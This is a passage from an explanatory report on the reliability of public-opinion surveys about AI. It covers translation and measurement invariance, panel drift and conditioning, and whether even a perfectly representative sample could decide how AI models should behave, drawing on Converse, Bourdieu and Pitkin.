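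Careful translation helps. For *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020), a survey of 10,005 people in eight countries, a company hired for its expertise in survey translation helped write guidelines for each question in each language, with fixed translations for key terms and answer scales. Global Dialogues uses automated translation and human adaptation for its questions, but only automated translation for what participants write during the discussion. A participant's vote on a statement written in another language is therefore partly a judgment of the translation.

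Researchers can also test whether translated questions work the same way across countries, a property called *measurement invariance*. The test needs several questions about the same attitude. *Configural* invariance means that the questions group together in the same way in each country. *Metric* invariance means that a given difference in attitude corresponds to the same difference in answers in every country. *Scalar* invariance means that people with the same attitude give the same answers on average, wherever they live. Without scalar invariance, a difference between two countries' averages may come from the questions rather than from what people think.

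Talik, Talik and Grassini (2025) tested a four-question scale of attitudes to AI on 511 people in Poland, 230 in the United Kingdom and 300 in the United States. Answers to the four questions were correlated in all three countries. But metric invariance, which requires each question to be linked equally strongly to the underlying attitude in every country, held only after the researchers let that link vary for one statement, that AI technology is "positive for humanity". The scale did not achieve scalar invariance, which is needed to compare average scores between countries.

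The wording may have contributed. The Polish version of that statement adds that AI "brings benefits to humanity", which is a more specific claim. But the Polish respondents were also older on average, and a different company recruited them, so the study can't show that the translation caused the problem. Still, the results show that comparing average attitudes is risky even among three fairly similar countries.

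In the 24-country study of whether people judged AI good or bad for humanity, Flanders and Nungsari repeated their analysis using only the background questions that had enough answers in every country, and the results barely changed. But they acknowledge that such checks don't show that the questions meant the same thing in every language.

Language differences can also make answers hard to compare within a single country. *Life satisfaction around the world* tested a short scale in 65 nations and 40 languages. In six countries, including Canada, India and the United Arab Emirates, it compared people who answered in different languages. Scalar invariance did not hold in any of the six, although Canada, China and India came close. Answers about a new technology are probably no more comparable across languages than answers about satisfaction with one's own life.

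How much a translation problem matters depends on what the researchers want to report. Suppose a translation makes a proposal sound more attractive and adds 10 points to its support among speakers of one language. If they make up a fifth of the sample, the global figure will be only 2 points too high, but a comparison between their country and another will be wrong by the full 10 points.

Ranking countries is somewhat safer than comparing their exact scores. *Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries* (2026) recommends this for its results on social liberalism, because several widely used measures of values have failed invariance tests. But rankings can also depend on how answers are scored. Some places moved up or down when *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (2026) applied other scoring methods to a survey of trust in scientists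 in 68 countries and regions.

Comparisons within a country are more reliable, since everyone there has usually answered the same version of the questions. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI. In every country, the least popular use was AI using lethal force without human control. If Germans tend to rate everything lower than Americans do, that will lower all six German ratings without changing their order. A poor translation could change the order in one country, but is unlikely to have produced the same result in all nine.

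## What happens when the people in a panel change between surveys?

A survey result can change even if nobody's opinion does, because different people may have answered. Anthropic found that 64 percent of Americans worried about AI causing job loss. If its next survey finds 60 percent, some people may have become less worried. But the population may also have changed, since every year some people die and others turn 16, or YouGov's panel may have gained and lost members. Taking the first survey may also have changed how some panelists answered the second, which researchers call *panel conditioning*.

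When survey results change, a developer wants to know whether people changed their minds or the population changed. Changes in panel membership and panel conditioning can produce similar shifts in the results even when the public hasn't changed. *Composition drift* is change over time in who is in a panel or sample, including changes that quotas and weights don't capture. For example, a panel could keep the same mix of ages and education levels for years while people keener on technology gradually replaced other members.

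A panel that understates worry by 5 points in both surveys still measures the change between them correctly. But if the error changes between surveys, the measured change will be wrong. This happened in the vaccine surveys of 2021, two of which overstated how fast vaccination was increasing.

### Splitting a change into two parts

Researchers can divide the change in a result into a part that comes from the sizes of groups and a part that comes from opinions within them:

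total change = Σ (change in share × old opinion) + Σ (new share × change in opinion)

Each sum covers all the groups in the sample. The example below uses Anthropic's figures for worry about job loss, 54 percent among daily users at work and 70 percent among non-users. It treats these as the only two groups and invents their shares of the panel:

| | Daily users' share of the panel | Daily users who worry | Non-users who worry | Everyone who worries |
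|---|---|---|---|---|
| First survey | 20% | 54% | 70% | 66.8% |
| Second survey, more users | 40% | 54% | 70% | 63.6% |
| Second survey, more users and more worried users | 40% | 60% | 70% | 66.0% |

In the second row, worry falls by 3.2 points although neither group's opinion has changed. The first sum is 0.20 × 54 − 0.20 × 70 = −3.2, and the second is zero. In the third row, the larger share of users still lowers the result by 3.2 points, but users' growing worry raises it by 0.40 × 6 = 2.4 points. The total falls by 0.8 points, so an analyst who looked only at that figure would see almost no change.

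The formula doesn't show why the share of users rose. If the panel recruited more of them, nobody changed their mind and the fall of 3.2 points didn't happen in the population. If AI use rose just as much in the population, the fall is real. Some of the people who took up AI must then have become less worried, unless the new users were less worried to begin with and replaced people who had left the population. The first sum can therefore include the effect of people changing their minds as they moved between groups.

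This makes it risky to weight a series of surveys to a fixed level of AI use. Weighting both surveys in the example to 20 percent users gives 66.8 percent each time. That is correct if only the panel changed, but it hides a real fall if the public changed too. The analyst needs a new, independent estimate of AI use for each survey.

Anthropic did not weight on AI use, so a repeat survey with the same method would show a rise in use whether it happened among the public or only on YouGov's panel. Readers couldn't tell which from the margin of error. If both surveys had a margin of 0.6 points, the margin for the difference between them would be about 0.85 points, so a fall of 3.2 points would look conclusive even if it came entirely from new panelists.

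### Pew's three identical surveys

Opt-in samples can be quite consistent over short periods. Pew Research Center ran the same survey in April, May and June 2018 for *Assessing the consistency of online opt-in polls*, using the same supplier and quotas and about 2,000 people each time. The survey had 95 questions and left out subjects such as the coming midterm elections, on which opinion might really have changed in three months.

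Answers to only two of the 95 questions differed significantly. The share of people who used a computer every day fell from 72 percent in April to 63 percent in June, and the share who found a great deal of meaning in being outdoors fell from 52 to 46 percent. Of 285 answer categories, 267 differed by 3 percentage points or less from month to month. Results for groups such as people without a college education were about as steady.

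Pew thinks the two differences may have been noise, and neither was statistically significant after weighting. But chance doesn't explain the computer-use result very convincingly. In random samples of 2,000 people, a nine-point gap is about six standard errors, which would almost never happen by chance even across 95 questions. A large gap also remained after weighting, which makes tests less sensitive. The supplier may well have sent a somewhat different mix of people in June. One odd result out of 95 is still a good record, but computer use is more closely related to AI than most of the other subjects.

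With samples of this size, the study would usually have missed a change as small as 2 points. It also covered only one supplier and three months, whereas a developer might wait a year or more between surveys.

Pew also cautions that estimates can be wrong in the same way every time. *On the Internet, No One Knows You're an Activist* (Hopkins and Gorton, 2024) describes a panel of 11,000 volunteers in Pennsylvania who were surveyed from 2020 to 2022. Few people dropped out, and political attitudes were very stable. But among members who could be matched to voting records, 87 percent had voted in the 2018 midterm election, compared with 58 percent in the state. A steady trend from this panel would have reflected the attitudes of highly political Pennsylvanians.

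### How a panel's membership changes

The people in a panel may change when the company advertises in new places, changes what it pays, or merges with another panel, which it may do without telling its customers. Some suppliers fill a single survey from dozens of panels, so the mix of respondents can change even when each panel stays the same. Routing people between surveys can also change the mix. Hopkins and Gorton cite earlier work showing that the people who answer online opt-in surveys can change significantly within a few months.

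#### Prolific and the TikTok video

A panel's membership can also change suddenly. In July 2021, a teenager posted a TikTok video recommending Prolific as a way to earn money, and it drew more than 4 million views. According to Prolific's account, *We recently went viral on TikTok* (Charalambides, 2021), about 30,000 people signed up, mostly women in their 20s. A member of a Stanford laboratory, quoted by the news site Futurism, said that the platform's American pool had grown from 40,000 to 80,000 people and that some studies were now about 85 percent women. An increase of 40,000 is more than Prolific reported, so the number of new members is uncertain.

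Prolific's chief technology officer estimated that the inflow disrupted about 4,600 studies, roughly a third of those active at the time, according to Boing Boing's *Video by teenager on TikTok disrupts 4,600 survey studies* (2021). He thought researchers could salvage the vast majority of them.

Prolific had normally balanced its samples only when researchers asked. It credited platform fees to researchers whose studies had fewer than 25 percent men, and temporarily offered its demographically balanced samples for free. It also let researchers exclude people who had joined after the video. Charalambides warns that this would leave them with more experienced participants. Panel conditioning might therefore be a greater concern in studies that excluded the new arrivals.

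Gender quotas would have prevented the most obvious damage, but they would not have made the newcomers resemble the young women who were already members. Someone who joins after watching a video about easy money may have different views on work, or on AI, from someone who joined because she enjoys academic studies. Researchers noticed the change because they recorded gender and the imbalance was extreme. If a popular video about AI tools had brought in 30,000 AI enthusiasts with an ordinary mix of ages and genders, they might not have noticed.

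#### Changes in Global Dialogues

The membership of Global Dialogues, which recruits through Prolific, has also varied. On Hadfield and Konya's index, its first seven surveys scored between 0.979 and 0.996 for gender, but the scores for continents were less steady:

| Survey | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent score | 0.832 | 0.830 | 0.886 | 0.883 | 0.773 | 0.802 | 0.796 |

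The score fell by 0.11 between the fourth and fifth surveys, so at least 11 percent of the sample's makeup must have shifted from some continents to others. If average answers to a question differed by 20 points between the continents whose share grew and those whose share shrank, the unweighted result would have changed by at least 2.2 points even if nobody had changed their mind.

Weighting by continent would correct that particular error. A steady score doesn't prove that the panel's membership was steady. The first and second surveys had almost the same score, but one could have had too many Europeans and the other too many Africans. Hadfield and Konya describe the scores as "remarkably stable across waves". That is fair for their most detailed comparison, by country, gender and age, where every score was between 0.33 and 0.36, but less fair for continents.

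Because the effective samples are so small, a change of up to about 10 points between two surveys could also be due to chance.

#### People who leave, and people who stay

When researchers survey the same people repeatedly, some drop out. An American election study lost 36 percent of its panel in less than a year of monthly interviews (Hillygus and Snell, 2015, *Longitudinal Surveys*). Younger people and those who live alone are more likely to leave, and people who care about the subject are more likely to stay. Weights can correct the age balance, but Hillygus and Snell cite research suggesting that demographic weights alone are probably not enough. In a repeated survey about AI, people who find the subject dull might gradually drop out of every age group.

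Losing even a few people can change a small study's results. *From Prefabricated Content to Situated Generation* (2026) followed museum professionals' views of AI from 2023, when it had 23 participants, to 2026, when it had 19. Its only two collection researchers left the study before the 2025 interviews, and one of them had been strongly resistant to AI. The paper warns that some of the apparent softening in attitudes may have come from their departure.

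The people who stay in a panel also change. In 2026 the survey company SSRS reported that 42 percent of its panelists, when asked again within 12 months, gave a different answer about how often they talked to their neighbors. When panelists reported a new level of education, they also reported a different political ideology in 40 percent of cases. Some of this may be careless answering rather than real change. Either way, the panel's totals can look stable while many individual records go out of date.

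Outdated profiles can put the wrong people in a quota. If a company asks people whether they use AI when they join its panel, then uses those answers to fill a quota of non-users two years later, some of the people it invites will have become daily users. SSRS tries to prevent such errors by updating its panelists' profiles every year.

### New and long-standing panelists

New panelists tend to differ from long-standing ones. Kristin Cavallaro, an analyst at the panel company SSI, described a test of whether this happens because panelists change or because certain kinds of people leave. SSI surveyed more than 2,000 of its panelists in January 2011. A year later, only 770 were still active, and SSI invited them and a group of new members to take the same survey.

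Long-standing and newer members gave different answers on many subjects. Among people who had been members for more than six months, 51 percent said they waited a long time before buying new technology, compared with 36 percent of newer members. But the long-standing members' overall results did not differ from those in 2011, and about 60 percent of their individual answers were identical.

SSI checked the 2011 answers of the people who later left and found that they had already answered almost every question differently from those who stayed. This is fairly good evidence that selective dropout, rather than panel conditioning, made long-standing members unusual. However, SSI had an interest in showing that taking surveys does not distort its panelists' answers, and Cavallaro does not say how many of the 770 took the second survey.

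The difference in technology habits matters most for AI surveys. If newcomers rose from 20 to 40 percent of a sample, the share of slow adopters would fall by 3 points (0.20 × 15), even though no individual had changed. This could happen whenever a company recruits heavily to enlarge its panel.

Cavallaro nevertheless argues against quotas on length of membership. People constantly join and leave, and the balance between newcomers and veterans should stay stable as long as a company recruits in the same way. That is reasonable, but customers usually can't verify that a company hasn't changed how it recruits.

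### Can taking surveys change people's answers?

Panel conditioning can work in two ways. Taking a survey may change people's views and habits. For instance, someone asked about AI might start reading about it. Or it may change only how people report them, as when panelists learn that saying yes brings follow-up questions and start saying no.

There is good evidence that surveys can change behavior. Hillygus and Snell describe a study of the 1964 US election which concluded that a pre-election interview raised reported voting by seven percentage points. In another study, asking mothers whether their children were up to date with immunizations led to higher vaccination rates. But other studies found little or no effect, and researchers can't predict very well when one will occur.

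The best recent test suggests that panel conditioning is a small problem, at least on a randomly recruited panel whose surveys cover many subjects. Pew Research Center's *Measuring the Risks of Panel Conditioning in Survey Research* (2021) describes an experiment with the center's own panel. After a survey about news in November 2019, Pew randomly assigned 1,000 panelists to receive no more questions on the subject for 11 months. It invited the other 10,855 to six more surveys about news. In August 2020, both groups and a group of new recruits took another survey.

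Pew tested whether repeated questions made people more interested in news, and found no evidence that panelists who received more of them reported following it more. It also compared longer-standing and newer members over five years and checked official voting records. Joining the panel seemed to make people slightly more likely to register to vote, but not more likely to vote.

In three of six analyses, panelists reported following or discussing the news less after joining the panel. Pew thinks they had probably started answering more honestly, since people tend to exaggerate good habits to strangers. This explanation is plausible but hard to prove.

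The findings may not carry over to AI. Most people already have news and voting habits that a survey is unlikely to disturb, but many people's opinions about AI are newer. NORC notes that earlier studies of online panels found modest conditioning for some kinds of questions, such as tests of knowledge, and that little systematic research exists on panels that serve many clients. The museum study also raises the possibility that yearly interviews led its participants to pay more attention to AI or to rehearse a story about how their views had developed.

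Members of opt-in panels also take surveys for many other companies. Someone answering Anthropic's first survey might have taken ten others about AI that year, so the first survey in a series does not cleanly measure people's views before conditioning. If members are equally experienced in each survey, conditioning may not distort the trend, but an influx of newcomers would.

#### Why a fresh sample does not settle the matter

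The usual test for conditioning is to give the same survey to a *refreshment sample*, a new group of people who have not taken it before. *Identifying Panel Conditioning with Refreshment Samples* (Okubo, 2026) shows that this test can't separate conditioning from dropout without further assumptions.

Suppose 1,000 randomly chosen people take a survey and 800 return for the next one. Of those who return, 60 percent worry about AI, compared with 66 percent of a fresh random sample. The first survey may have reassured people, or worried people may have been more likely to drop out.

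If the fresh sample is accurate, about 660 of the original 1,000 people would now be worried had they never taken a survey. If that includes all 200 people who dropped out, it leaves 460 of the 800 who returned, or 57.5 percent. If it includes none of them, it leaves 660 of the 800, or 82.5 percent. Of the people who returned, 60 percent said they were worried, so the first survey might have raised worry among them by up to 2.5 percentage points, lowered it by up to 22.5, or had no effect.

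The range narrows as fewer people drop out. If all 1,000 had returned, dropout couldn't explain any of the gap. Researchers can also narrow the range by making assumptions about who leaves, for example that people who drop out differ from the rest by the same amount in every survey. Okubo shows that several fresh samples at different times can narrow it further, but only when combined with such assumptions. Opt-in panels have an additional problem, because the pool that supplies the fresh samples may also have changed.

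### Ways to detect and correct drift

A company can't prevent every change in its panel, but it can design a series of surveys so that large changes are easier to spot.

Re-interviewing some respondents is the most direct way to find out whether individuals changed their minds. It also measures change more precisely than surveying new people does, because the same people's answers tend to be similar from one survey to the next. If about 65 percent of people worry about job loss, two separate random samples of 1,000 people each give a margin of error of about 4.2 points for the change. If the same 1,000 people answer both times and their answers have a correlation of 0.7, the margin falls to about 2.3 points, small enough to detect a change of 3.2 points.

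But re-interviewing shows only how those people changed. It misses people who have just become old enough to take part, and it is vulnerable to dropout and conditioning. According to *A review and evaluation of the use of longitudinal approaches* (2019), which covers business surveys, a series based on changes among the same respondents can drift from the true level. Statisticians then have to correct it periodically against a separate benchmark. A mixture of returning and new respondents seems better than either alone.

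**Stable benchmark questions** are an easy way to detect changes in a panel. A survey can ask about something that should hardly change in a year, such as whether people have served in the military. A large jump suggests that the sample has changed. The best questions concern something stable that is also related to views on AI. Anthropic's question about early adoption may qualify. If the share of early adopters rose from 30 to 40 percent in a year, a change in the panel would be a likely explanation, though AI itself might have made some people more adventurous.

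Surveying a probability sample alongside the panel can show whether the gap between the two is growing. If the panel is 4 points more favorable to AI than the probability sample in one year and 12 points more favorable the next, the panel has probably drifted. But two probability samples of 1,000 people could not confirm or rule out a 3.2-point fall. Samples of 5,000 would reduce the margin of error for the change to about 1.9 points, but they would be expensive. Falling response rates could also make the probability sample drift.

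When a developer changes suppliers, it is sensible to use both at once for a time. If the old supplier's panel gives 64 percent and the new one's gives 60 percent in the same month, the 4-point difference is not a change in public opinion. The developer can then adjust the earlier results or start a new series. Hillygus and Snell recommend the same kind of calibration whenever researchers change a survey's design. But the adjustment may differ from question to question, and it may not hold for long if either panel keeps changing.

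Publishing recruitment sources lets other researchers look for drift, although it does not correct it. A supplier could report which panels respondents came from, when they joined and how many surveys they had taken. Analysts could then compare new panel members with long-standing ones, or repeat the analysis without people from a source that was new that year. Companies may regard some of this information as a trade secret, but Prolific has a filter for joining dates, so at least one company could supply part of it.

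### The Swiss surveys of 2022 and 2023

*Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) is a good case for applying these checks. It draws on surveys of 1,514 people in Switzerland in January and February 2022, before ChatGPT launched, and 1,488 in July and August 2023. The survey company gfs Bern set quotas on age, gender and language region, then weighted the answers on those traits and on education and political orientation.

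Respondents judged whether AI should make seven kinds of decision, including approving loans, diagnosing patients and releasing prisoners. Averaged over the seven, the share who found this "not acceptable at all" rose from 23.9 to 30.1 percent. The share who wanted humans to decide without any help from AI rose from 18.0 to 25.5 percent.

Differences between the two surveys may reflect a change in Swiss opinion, or gfs Bern may have reached different people. The paper doesn't list the second possibility among its limitations, and its methods section doesn't explain how the company recruited respondents. It analyzes the two surveys as separate samples, so it can't show whether any individual changed their mind.

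The paper contains some reassuring evidence that the two samples were similar. Before weighting, the average age was 49.7 in the first survey and 50.3 in the second, and the share with university degrees went from 49 to 47 percent. More usefully, both surveys measured digital skills by asking people how familiar they were with terms such as "phishing" and "cache". The average score was 3.29 in 2022 and 3.34 in 2023, a difference small enough to be chance. This question works as a stable benchmark, and the similar scores suggest that the second sample was not much less comfortable with technology than the first.

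Digital skills are only loosely related to views on AI, though. Changes in membership could explain the whole rise in "not acceptable at all" only if people with that view were about 37 percent more likely to take part in 2023 than in 2022, relative to everyone else. For the rise in support for human-only decisions, the figure is about 56 percent. Changes that large are possible, but there is no direct sign of them, so a real shift in opinion seems the better explanation for most of the rise.

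An analyst can't use the decomposition to test the effect of chatbot use. In the 2023 survey, 45 percent of respondents said they had at least tried ChatGPT, but the 2022 survey had no equivalent question. A question about older technology, such as voice assistants or automatic translation, would have allowed a rough comparison.

Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that the shift may also partly reflect changing ideas of what AI is, even though both surveys defined it with the same examples, such as digital assistants and facial recognition. Someone whose attitude to loan software had not changed might have answered differently in 2023 because they were thinking of a chatbot inventing facts. None of the checks on panel membership would detect this.

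Re-interviewing would have helped the most. Suppose that 500 of the 2022 respondents had taken the survey again in 2023, alongside 1,000 new people. The combination of results would have narrowed down the explanation:

| Change among the 500 returning people | Change between the 2022 sample and the new people | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection of AI rises by 6 points | Rises by 6 points | People changed their minds |
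| No change | Rises by 6 points | The company reached different people in 2023 |
| Rises by 6 points | No change | The first survey affected people, or a change in membership hid a real shift |

For any one of the seven decisions, the margin of error on the change among the 500 returning people would have been about 4 points if their answers in the two years had a correlation of 0.5. That is small enough to detect a rise of 6 points.

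Most of these checks have to begin with the first survey, because a question left out in 2022 can't be added afterward. Anthropic is in a better position because YouGov could invite some of the 51,993 people who took part in 2025 to answer again, and could repeat the questions about AI use and early adoption. A random sample that began with the second survey couldn't show how the panel had changed since the first, but it could track any later drift.

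## Would a perfectly representative sample settle how a model should behave?

A perfectly representative sample would not settle how a model should behave. If every adult in the country answered a survey about AI, there would be no sampling error, and a developer would know exactly how many people gave each answer. The developer would still have to decide what the answers meant, how to combine them and whether to act on them.

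The argument for building a panel's answers into a model has four steps:

1. The sample mirrors the public.
2. Its answers express the public's values.
3. A developer can combine those values into one instruction.
4. The developer ought to follow that instruction.

Better sampling supports only the claim that the sample mirrors the public. The other claims can be false even if everyone takes part.

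### Passing opinions and considered values

A value here means something a person would stand by after thinking about it. A survey answer may not meet that standard, because someone who has never wondered whether chatbots should discuss politics can still tick a box.

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse published an analysis of interviews that asked the same Americans about policy at intervals of about two years. On a typical question, only about 65% of people took the same side twice, compared with the 50% expected if everyone had answered at random. He estimated that 90% of members of Congress would have been consistent. Converse concluded that many people had no real opinion on these questions and answered more or less at random.

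His simplest model divides the public into a share *s* with fixed opinions and a remainder who flip a coin each time:

share on the same side twice = s + (1 − s) / 2

If 65 percent take the same side twice, *s* is 30 percent. This is only a rough guide, because the model fitted one of his questions almost perfectly and the others less well.

Even a survey of everyone could hide how many people have no fixed opinion. Suppose that 30 percent of people have fixed opinions on whether chatbots should discuss politics, with 80 percent of them in favor, and that everyone else answers at random. Then 0.30 × 80 + 0.70 × 50, or 59 percent, will answer in favor. The result of a second survey will also be 59 percent, although 35 percent of people will have switched sides.

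Later researchers have disputed Converse's explanation. In *The Strength of Issues*, Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008) attribute the unstable answers to the survey questions. A person with a settled view may misread one question or hesitate between two options, but such errors tend to cancel out across many questions on the same subject. When the researchers averaged many answers on a broad issue, such as government involvement in the economy, people's positions were much more stable than their answers to single questions. *Static Stability and Evolving Constraint* also found surprisingly stable preferences in surveys that re-interviewed people in the 1970s, 1990s and 2010s.

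Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2018) dispute this defense. People who know where the parties stand on an issue have much more stable opinions about it, which suggests that the instability lies in the opinions themselves. More recently, Jenke and King ran nine tests of whether flawed questions caused the instability. According to a trade press report, PPC Land's *Harvard finds better surveys still cannot cut 23% flip rate*, improving the questions did not reduce how often people changed their answers.

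This dispute remains open, but even if the more optimistic researchers are right, the stable positions they found are on broad issues, and an AI developer needs to give a model much narrower instructions. Someone may firmly believe that AI companies need regulation but have no view on whether a chatbot should volunteer a warning when a user asks about fasting.

People's stated principles may also differ from their choices. Rodemann and colleagues cite a finding from PRISM that people's preferences in conversations with AI models departed from those they had stated in an earlier survey. A person might ask for blunt honesty and then prefer the more flattering of two answers. Rodemann and colleagues think people are fairly good at defining rational principles and bad at following them, which would favor the stated principle. But the person may never have wanted blunt honesty as much as they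 thought. A larger sample would show how common the conflict is, but not whether a model should follow the principle or the choice.

PRISM's participants wrote their principles in a survey of about 20 questions that took a median of 13 minutes. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale call the results "top of mind" preferences, but add that such answers can still reveal underlying attitudes, because people mention what matters most to them when nobody prompts them. That seems right, but it supports treating the answers only as a starting point.

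#### When one answer depends on another

Some survey answers can change because a person's preference on one issue depends on what happens on another, rather than because the person answered carelessly. For example, someone might want chatbots to give medical advice only if the company is liable for mistakes. *Nonseparable Preferences, Measurement Error, and Unstable Survey Responses* reports two survey experiments in which such preferences explained why answers changed with the order of the questions.

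If a survey asks about each behavior separately, a developer could follow the majority every time and still build a model that few people want. Suppose that a company is considering whether to let its chatbot give more detailed medical advice and whether to remove the warnings from it:

| What people want | Share of the public |
|---|---|
| More detail, with the warnings | 30% |
| No extra detail, without the warnings | 30% |
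| More detail, without the warnings | 25% |
| No change | 15% |

When asked about each change separately, 55 percent want more detail and 55 percent want the warnings removed, but only 25 percent want both. OpenAI acknowledges a version of this problem in its 2025 study. For example, participants judged erotica without considering children's safety or emotional reliance on the chatbot.

### Who chooses the questions

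In *Public Opinion Does Not Exist* (1973), the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu argued that polls rest on three doubtful assumptions: that everyone can have an opinion, that all opinions carry the same weight, and that people agree on which questions are worth asking. He thought these assumptions would distort the results even if pollsters did everything else properly, so complaints about unrepresentative samples mostly missed the point.

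Bourdieu's objection to counting everyone's opinion has a practical side, because pollsters have to decide what to do with people who don't answer. In one of his examples, 20 percent of people support the government, 50 percent oppose it and 30 percent give no answer. If the pollster drops the last group, opposition rises from 50 to 71 percent. He also observed that non-answers were more common among less educated people on questions that required knowledge. Many questions about AI require knowledge, so dropping non-answers could make a representative sample less representative.

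To show who decides what polls ask, Bourdieu and his colleagues looked through the files of several French polling institutes for questions about education. They found fewer than 20 from 1960 to 1963 and more than 200 from the years after the May 1968 protests. The institutes had often asked whether politics belonged in secondary schools, but very rarely whether the curriculum should change. Bourdieu thought polls reflected the concerns of people in power, who could pay for them.

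AI companies have the same influence over their own surveys. Anthropic's respondents could choose only three hopes from the company's list, so adding another attractive hope would have taken choices away from the others. They could not choose a hope that was missing from the list. OpenAI says the prompts it selected shaped the feedback it received. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* reviewed 44 papers that used public surveys about AI, and 38 reported no feedback from participants at the design stage. Fourteen claimed to have representative samples.

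Bourdieu's argument goes too far if it means that such answers are worthless. A company deciding whether its chatbot may write erotica has good reason to ask about erotica, even if few people would have raised the subject. Other sociologists, as *Policing Opinions* notes, define public opinion as what polls measure. That doesn't help a developer much, because it makes a poll accurate by definition and leaves open whether the answers are worth following.

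Letting participants write the statements, as in the 2023 experiment on rules for Claude, reduces the sponsor's control but doesn't eliminate it. The researchers there still supplied the first 21 statements and decided which contributions to exclude.

### What alignment researchers mean by values

A developer that wants to train a model on "human values" would have trouble finding a definition in the research. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers about aligning AI with values in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* and found that 79 percent neither defined nor described values. In total, 82 percent used preferences as a proxy for values, usually a choice between two answers, and 91 percent did not name a particular group whose values the model should follow.

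These figures are approximate. Two reviewers read each paper, and they agreed about 75 percent of the time on whether it defined value, which is only modestly better than chance when most papers fall into the same category. The selection of papers also affects the results. Smart and colleagues began with four influential papers, mostly about training models on human feedback, and chose from the most cited papers of 2016 to 2024 that cited those four, so the collection is likely to contain a lot of work on preferences.

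The general pattern is still believable, and it matters for how developers describe their results. A preference between two answers can reflect a moral conviction or a dislike of bullet points, and the training data record both in the same way. In one of the more careful papers in the review, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) said that their method aligned GPT-3 with the preferences of a specific group, mostly their own labelers and researchers. With a representative sample, a developer could replace "labelers and researchers" with "American adults", but would still be describing preferences.

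### Can better questions solve this?

Researchers can reply that these faults come from bad surveys and that better ones would get closer to people's values. Three improvements seem promising, though each has a drawback.

Repeating questions can separate settled opinions from random answers. Converse found that people who had raised a subject without prompting had substantially more stable opinions on it, which began to approach the stability of party loyalties. An AI developer could likewise ask people several related questions, or the same one a few months apart, and give more weight to consistent answers. But people with settled views on AI are unlikely to be a cross-section of the public, so if only 30 percent of a perfectly representative sample counted, the result would probably no longer be representative.

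Concrete questions give people something definite to judge, as OpenAI's sample answers did. But nobody can judge every case, so someone has to turn a few hundred judgments into a general rule. OpenAI writes that deciding whether such judgments support a broader change is not an exact science, and that the only way to be sure would be to go back and ask people about the rule itself.

**Deliberation** gives people time, information and the chance to hear objections. It addresses the complaint that respondents have never thought about the question and lets them consider several behaviors together, so it is probably the best available answer to Converse. As with Global Dialogues, though, the conclusions describe people who have taken part in a discussion. At best, they estimate what the public would think if everyone had done the same. They may also depend on which experts and documents the organizers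 chose, which raises a milder version of Bourdieu's question about who sets the agenda.

### Combining disagreements into one model

Even carefully considered values conflict. In PRISM, 15 percent of participants mentioned how human a chatbot should seem. Of these, 57 percent wanted it to seem human, 33 percent did not, and the rest had mixed feelings.

Suppose that everyone has thought through how a model should behave. On a scale from 0 (like a machine) to 10 (like a person), 60 percent of the public want a 9 and 40 percent want a 1. The average is 0.60 × 9 + 0.40 × 1, or 5.8, which nobody asked for. Majority rule gives everyone a 9. Separate defaults give each group what it wants.

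Suppose a company is considering whether its chatbot should reply with diagrams instead of text. Ninety percent of people find diagrams slightly more convenient, and each gains 1 point. The other 10 percent have poor eyesight and can't use the diagrams, so each loses 20 points. For every 100 people, the change adds 90 points and takes away 200.

| Rule | Human-like manner, 60 to 40 | Diagrams in place of text, 90 to 10 |
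|---|---|---|
| Average | A moderately human-like manner for everyone | Text for everyone |
| Majority rule | A very human-like manner for everyone | Diagrams for everyone |
| Separate defaults | Each group gets its preferred manner | Diagrams for most people, text for those who need it |

The same perfect sample therefore supports different models. It can't show which rule to use, because that depends on how much protection a minority deserves. Averaging also requires a measure of how much each person gains or loses, which a ranking of answers doesn't provide. The 2023 experiment used another rule, multiplying support across groups, which protects a minority only if its members vote alike often enough for the software to identify them as a group.

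Developers may end up with majority rule without having chosen it. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common training method, uses pairs of answers and makes the model more likely to give the one that people preferred. If 60 percent of people prefer answer A to answer B, and the model was equally likely to give either before training, the best fit to the data is:

odds of A over B = (0.60 / 0.40)^(1/β)

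The setting β controls how closely the model stays to its earlier behavior. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, used a β of 0.1. With a 60–40 split in preferences, that gives odds of 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, so the model would give the majority's answer about 98 percent of the time. Training may stop short of this best fit. A representative sample would make the 60 percent accurate, but it would not prevent training from amplifying that majority.

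Separate defaults avoid much of this conflict, and OpenAI says its work could eventually lead to several defaults reflecting different values. Separate defaults work best when a setting affects only the person who chooses it. A user who turns off restrictions on targeted political messages affects the people who receive those messages, so the company still needs one rule for everybody. Someone also has to choose the behavior for users who never open the settings menu.

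### Resembling people and acting for them

Even if the public agrees on an instruction, whether a developer should follow it depends partly on what it means for a panel to "represent" the public.

The political theorist Hanna Pitkin gave the best-known analysis of the word "representation." At its core, Pitkin writes, it means that someone or something not literally present is nevertheless present in some other sense. That can happen in different ways. *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* contrasts a picture, which portrays its subject, with elected officials, who act for their voters.

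Survey researchers use "representative" in a sense close to what Pitkin called descriptive representation, in which the representative resembles the represented, as a picture resembles its subject. An official's position depends on what she called formalistic representation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, this consists of authorization, meaning how a representative obtains the position, and accountability. Either kind of representation can exist without the other. A legislature full of elderly lawyers doesn't look like the public but can make laws for it, because people voted for its members and can vote them out. A thousand perfectly chosen survey respondents have no right to make laws for anyone, even though they look like the public.

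If a survey's sample resembles the public, a company can call the survey representative, but that resemblance doesn't show that the public chose the rules for the company's model. No member of the public authorized YouGov's panelists to decide how Claude should behave, and the panelists never claimed that authority.

#### Should developers keep the final say?

Companies don't normally need public authorization to design a product, and there are good reasons to let developers overrule a survey. A majority may want something illegal or seriously harmful to a minority. Respondents may have missed dangers that arise only at scale, such as the political targeting that OpenAI cited. OpenAI's internal review also considered whether a model can reliably tell what a user intends. A developer is easier to blame than an anonymous panel, and survey results would be a poor defense if a model gave dangerous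 advice.

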